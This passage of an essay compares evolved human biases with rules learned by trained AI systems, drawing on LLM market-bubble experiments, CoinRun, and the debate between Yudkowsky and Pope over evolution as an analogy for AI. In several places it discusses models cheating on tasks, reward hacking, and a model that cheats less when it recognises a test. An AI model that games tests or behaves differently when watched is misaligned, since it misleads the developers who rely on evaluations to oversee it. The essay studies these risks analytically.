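Their market makes bubbles easier to sustain. Agents don't trade in it. Six agents forecast the next price, and a computer sets the current one:

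price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 98.1 if everyone forecasts 100, so a badly mistaken forecast almost comes true when everyone shares it. Agents earn points only for accurate forecasts, and none if they are off by more than 7, so an agent that sees a bubble coming does best to predict it. In Henning and colleagues' market, by contrast, someone who buys at 30 and still holds the share at the end gets back only 14.

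| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6, mostly from 2024 or earlier | 14 | 15, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash |
| Agents in each market | 20, or 24 when mixed | 20, or 24 when mixed | 6 |
| What earns money or points | Trading | Trading, with bonuses for accurate forecasts | Accurate forecasts |
| Markets with one model | Two models rational, three human-like, one erratic | Almost no mispricing to severe mispricing | Five models formed bubbles, ten did not |
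| Markets with several models | One bubble in three markets | Mispricing often between that of the two models | Bubbles in about half of 50 runs |

Ouyang and Sui found that, in the same market, prices were typically about 11 units from the true value with Llama 3.1 70B but only about 0.2 units away with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. They suggest that changes in design and instruction training may explain the difference. If training was the main cause, later training can change market behaviour far more than one might expect from Itzhak and colleagues' results. Ouyang and Sui also made bubbles smaller with prompts that discouraged particular biases and larger with prompts that encouraged them.

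The studies also use different standards for mispricing. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble only if the price stays above five times the true value for at least three periods. GPT-4o Mini formed no bubbles by this standard, although its prices averaged 26% above the true value. In the other two studies' markets, the same standard would require a price above 70. Ouyang and Sui called it severe mispricing when GPT-4o Mini's prices were typically off by about 10 units, or almost three-quarters of the true value.

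More reasoning does not always help. Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B always formed bubbles when it reasoned before answering, but never when they switched its reasoning off. They suggest that bubbles form only when a model is capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend but not capable enough to work out the true value and stick to it. Ouyang and Sui's traders also extrapolated. After a 10% price rise, they forecast a price ten periods later that was about 6 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have.

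Mixing models made the outcome much less predictable, which testing each model alone would not have revealed. Saxena and colleagues combined six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. Some runs stayed near 60 throughout, while others were calm for 25 periods and then produced a bubble.

Advanced models can also adapt their forecasting strategy to the agents around them. Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Each model started by forecasting 60, as it did among copies of itself, then switched to following the trend. Switching made sense because forecasts of 60 earned nothing while the other agents were driving the price far above that level. An agent following a fixed rule from training would not have switched so quickly.

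The switch had different effects in the two cases. GPT-5 Mini moved cautiously, which dampened the bubbles. It earned an average of 320 points a period, less than the Qwen agents in its market. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast, which made the price swings worse. It earned 536 points, more than the Qwen agents in its market.

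## Whether evolved and trained rules fail in the same way

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash changed their forecasts when the market around them changed, but the agents in CoinRun kept running to the wall after the coin had moved. So AI systems only sometimes fail the way Lo thinks investors do. The general argument for expecting such failures relies on a similarity between natural selection and training.

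### The argument from analogy

Natural selection keeps rules that lead to more offspring, and training keeps rules that score more points. Both depend only on the results of the behaviour a rule produces, so neither distinguishes between two rules that have always produced the same behaviour. For example, detecting grass works as well as detecting cows if every training image of a cow includes grass and no other image does.

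Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the standard human example in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a taste for them led people to food they needed. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but our taste buds are the same. Yudkowsky borrowed his title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited rather than try to maximise their reproductive success. Yudkowsky wrote that a person who did try to maximise it would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

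Suppose a forager needs 2,500 calories a day and never finds more than 2,400. "Eat all the sweet and fatty food you can find" and "eat it until you reach 2,500" lead to the same meals, so selection can't favour one over the other. In a town with 4,000 calories within reach, someone following the first rule eats 1,500 too many.

This shows how a misfire can happen, but not how often to expect one. Selection might have produced the second rule, and the town might never have been built. Predicting a failure requires evidence about which rule the process tends to produce and which situations come later.

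### Testing the analogy by premise

The four premises of a misfire don't hold equally well for people and AI. The first, that there is a stable rule, holds best for small networks trained on one task, such as the CoinRun agents. It is less certain for people, because their loss aversion can depend on the range of amounts offered, and for language models, because they cheated much less on security problems when researchers told them not to.

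The second premise is that the rule did well in its earlier environment. Developers can look up a training score, but it may measure the wrong thing, such as how well a model predicts investors' writing instead of how well it invests. Tests on past markets can mislead too. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff date of the models' training data. The models had probably remembered some of what happened before that date, so the agents did well without having a good trading rule that could later fail.

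To test the third premise, AI researchers can move the coin and leave everything else unchanged. Nobody can run a similar experiment on the ancestral savannah. The closest substitute, the comparison of Hadza camps, produced evidence against the ancestral account of the endowment effect.

The fourth premise, that nothing has refitted the rule, is usually true of a deployed model. The model can adjust to what it reads during a task, but its weights stay fixed until its developers train it again. People keep learning, so a bias that persists through years of good feedback needs more explanation than a shortcut that persists through a few months of deployment.

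### The dispute over evolution as a guide to AI

Yudkowsky later used his example to warn about AI. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes people and their relatives pass on. But the people it produced hardly ever care about their genetic fitness, and care instead about ice cream, friendship and much else. Developers who train an AI system to do what they want might likewise get a system with other goals. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made this part of their case against building superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

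As a commenter argued in the discussion of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a developer can convey the intended rule only through training examples, and it may not be obvious which other rules also fit those examples. This is the core of the warning, and it does not depend on biology.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that the comparison between evolution and AI training matches up the wrong things. Evolution shapes the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and its rewards. The brain then learns most of its behaviour from its own experience, and that learning is lost at death. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, at two per second, while selection acts once in that time.

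On this view, modern people are a new training run of the same learning process their ancestors had, with different data. Evolution did not train them on gazelle meat and then deploy them among ice cream shops. Eating ice cream is one of the things their learning process rewards, so it is no surprise that they come to like it. Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have selected for valuing it, whereas AI systems will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

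Pope's distinction is sound. The genome corresponds to the training code and the scoring rule, and the learned connections in a brain correspond to a network's weights. An inherited taste for sugar is therefore more like a badly chosen reward than a trained network in a new setting, so reward hacking is a better comparison for it than CoinRun.

But Pope's objection doesn't apply to rules that people learned within their own lives. In Lo's bull-market example, the same person learns a rule and then meets different conditions, and this was also true of the people who learned the values of symbols in pairs. CoinRun also has the structure that Pope finds missing in the evolutionary example, because one trained system meets new inputs without further training.

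His remedy is to avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions, which he concedes is not easy. Another commenter objected that a system may find a bad action that never came up in training. The CoinRun agents could not run past the coin in training because it was always beside the wall, so nobody could have withheld a reward for running past it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if modern people are fresh training runs, then the goals a system ends up with depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing. He did not find that reassuring. He also argued that if people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, it would have been good news about AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least some bad news.

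That second argument is correct, but it doesn't show how bad the news is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training generally produces unintended goals. They think people would have ended up indifferent to genetic fitness with 99% probability if it does, and still with 90% probability if it doesn't, because evolution had such crude control. Learning that people are indifferent raises the 50% to only 52%, while learning that people pursue fitness would have cut it to 9%. On these numbers, Mowshowitz is right that evolution is evidence, and Pope loses little by ignoring it. They disagree over how far apart the 99% and the 90% should be.

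Pope answered that Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood him. He said he had meant to reject evolution as evidence for the specific prediction of a sudden jump in AI abilities, and to reject attempts to keep using it as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think training resembles human learning more than evolution, since training and human learning both adjust the connections that produce behaviour. A child who grows up in a village where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will predictably think so too. That seems right, but it concerns a situation much like the ones the child learned from. It doesn't tell us how the child will judge a financial product that nobody in the village had imagined.

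Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection and training differ, but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe, and caring about honesty was a simple way to do that. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts every number in a network to improve its score, can store far more patterns, so simple solutions are less necessary. They also warn against loose comparisons between AI and animals.

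Both sides agree that training gives finer control than selection. Pope, like Barnett and colleagues, expects this to make behaviour more predictable, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to remove the pressure that made some people sincerely honest. Researchers could test part of this on small networks by training some directly, producing others from a short evolved code that sets up a learning process, and then moving the coin for both.

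### Which differences matter

Developers choose the training environment, so they can make misfires rarer, but only if they know which features to vary. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun training levels made agents much more likely to seek it. *Selective Breeding as an Alternate Analogy for Gradient* compares developers to breeders, who also decide what to select for, although breeders have to wait for useful mutations.

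Retraining a model within weeks can make a misfire much shorter, though it doesn't prevent one. If conditions change once a year and retraining takes four weeks, the model has the wrong rule about 8% of the time. Under the same conditions, a population that needs 20 generations to adapt would never catch up. Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became more controllable this way, as OpenAI released them, found problems and patched them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the method is useless if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to correct it. For a trading agent that loses money, Barnett and colleagues have the better argument. Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut while removing an old one.

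Training controls behaviour more finely than evolution did, which mainly changes how the resulting rules misfire. Evolution had to work through rewards such as sweetness, which still shape behaviour in environments it never selected for. Training can fit a network closely to each kind of example, including the exceptions, so it should produce fewer crude rules and more narrow ones, such as being careful only on the kinds of question that graders check. A narrow rule does less damage each time it misfires, but developers are less likely to find it.

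A model can reason about its situation, as an investor can and a mayfly can't. Reasoning makes misfires rarer if the model notices that its environment has changed and can work out a better rule, as the forecasting agents did. It can't help if nothing in the model's input shows the change. It can also make things worse, as in KalshiBench, where extra reasoning made forecasts more overconfident.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it never cheats when it thinks it is being tested, cheats in 20% of other runs, and recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see it cheat in 2% of runs, while users see 20%. Mayflies do not recognise a plastic sheet as part of an experiment and change their behaviour. People change their behaviour under observation, as fund managers may when they protect their reputations, but nobody selects a whole generation of managers by how they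 act in the laboratory, the way developers can select models by how they act in tests.

Because of this difference, rules misfire more often in use than tests suggest, and the remedies above work less well. If developers retrain a model whenever they catch it cheating in a test, the model can improve its score by cheating less or by recognising more tests. Both rules do equally well in testing, and the forager's diet left the same ambiguity.

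### Copies that fail together

People differ in their attitudes to losses, so a change that ruins some may leave others unharmed. This variety protects a financial system, although Yudkowsky and Soares treat human variety as a bad sign in *Human Values Are Contingent*, because an engineer wants the same result every time. Copies of one model that apply the same rule to the same news face a systematic risk, like the animals in Brennan and Lo's model that all nested in the valley and drowned together when it rained.

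Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, develop this idea mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They prove that when agents share a faulty model, expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents there are.

If each trading agent has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given month, the average monthly loss is $10,000 per agent.

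| Arrangement of 10,000 agents | Average loss per agent in the worst 1% of months |
|---|---|
| Each fails independently | About $13,000 |
| Five equal groups, each using a different model with its own independent faults | About $220,000 |
| All use one model and fail together | $1 million |

Adding more agents would bring the first figure closer to $10,000 and leave the others unchanged. Using five models instead of one cuts the worst losses by more than three-quarters, which fits Nagaraj and Lee's advice to limit dependence on any single model, but the five must have different faults. Pope expects powerful AI systems to resemble one another because developers train them on much the same human text, most of it from one collection of web pages. He offers this as a reason to worry less about alien minds, but similar models may also share faults, which would make spreading risk across several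 of them less effective.

Different AI models can also fail together by following one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, harm increases as agents defer more to their peers. If agents defer more under stress, they share a source of risk even when they have no fault in common. The evidence from language models is mixed. They ignored other traders' purchases in one experiment but followed analysts' false ratings in another.

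Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. This follows largely from their assumption that no review can stop the harmful action in time. That assumption would be false at a firm that holds every large order until a person approves it.

Copies of a model do not always act alike. Ren and colleagues note that agents' decisions are not reliably repeatable on identical inputs, and firms give their agents different instructions and data. The available averages don't show how much these differences keep copies from making the same mistake at once. In one study they review, 26.7% of fake news items changed an agent's trade. If 100 copies responded independently, an item shown to all of them would change about 27 trades. If they responded identically, about one item in four would change all 100 trades and the rest would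 change none, which would be far harder for a market to absorb.

Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth in live markets. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters and call fitting them to real market data the central open problem. Agents already trade with real money in public contests, but Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct even one decision. US regulators replaced their main guidance on financial models in April 2026, and the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

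Researchers could start by sending the same altered headline to three groups in a simulated market: agents that different firms have built on one model, agents built on different models, and human traders. If the first group's mistakes coincide no more often than the humans' do, the firms' own instructions and data provide enough variety. If they coincide much more often, a supervisor would need to know which model each firm uses and watch for updates, because a vendor can change a hosted model for all its customers at once.

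### A matched pair

Overconfidence in contests and confident guessing under exam-style grading are good cases to compare because each has a mathematical model. In both, someone must decide whether to make a weak claim.

In the earlier example, a weaker individual's rival backs down half the time, but the rival could stop backing down. In the exam, a language model is 40% sure of an answer, and the penalty for a wrong answer rises from nothing to 3 points.

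| | Overconfidence in contests | Confident guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier environment | Rivals misjudge one another and may back down | Graders give nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know" |
| Average payoff of a weak claim there | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Change | Sellers of shares don't back down, and every trade has costs | Users can lose a lot by acting on a wrong answer |
| Average payoff after the change | −1 | −1.4 |
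| Direction of error | Claims too often | Answers too often |
| Remedy | Clear feedback on results, or markets where rivals can see confidence and withdraw | Subtract points for wrong answers and retrain |
| Evidence for the remedy | None for investors, and feedback on quizzes did not steadily help | None yet from training models under different penalties |

Evolved and trained rules err in the same direction. Neither the explanation for people's errors nor the one for models' errors accounts for their being too sure that their answers are accurate.

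Evolved and trained rules are less alike in how much we know about their earlier environments. Anyone can read the rules of a test, but nobody knows how the value of food or territory compared with the harm from a fight in our ancestors' contests. The contest model could predict either overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how the two compared.

Evolved overconfidence also depends on rivals in a way that guessing on a test does not. Overconfidence helps in a contest only because others make mistakes, and it helps less as it spreads. A guess on a test scores the same however many others are guessing. Comparing models' scores does create some rivalry, since a model that admits ignorance will rank below one that guesses. But that pressure falls on the developers, who, unlike contestants on a savannah, could relieve it by agreeing on a different way of grading.

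The two changes also differ in kind. A language model can face the same questions while its mistakes do more harm, so a developer who compares only the questions would find no shift. For the investor, the other side has stopped responding to confidence. A higher penalty for mistakes would correct the model's incentive directly, but investors already pay for each trade, and many still trade too much.

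It is also unclear whether either rule involves a false belief, since both the contestant and the language model could be bluffing. Researchers could test this by giving people and language models the same quiz, letting them answer "I don't know", and asking how confident they are in each answer. Wrong answers would lose 0, 1 or 9 points in different rounds. A person or model that reports its confidence accurately but keeps answering when unsure in the 9-point round has a bad rule for action. One that answers only when at least 90% sure, but is still wrong half the time, has the right rule and a false belief, which changing the penalty in training would not correct by itself.
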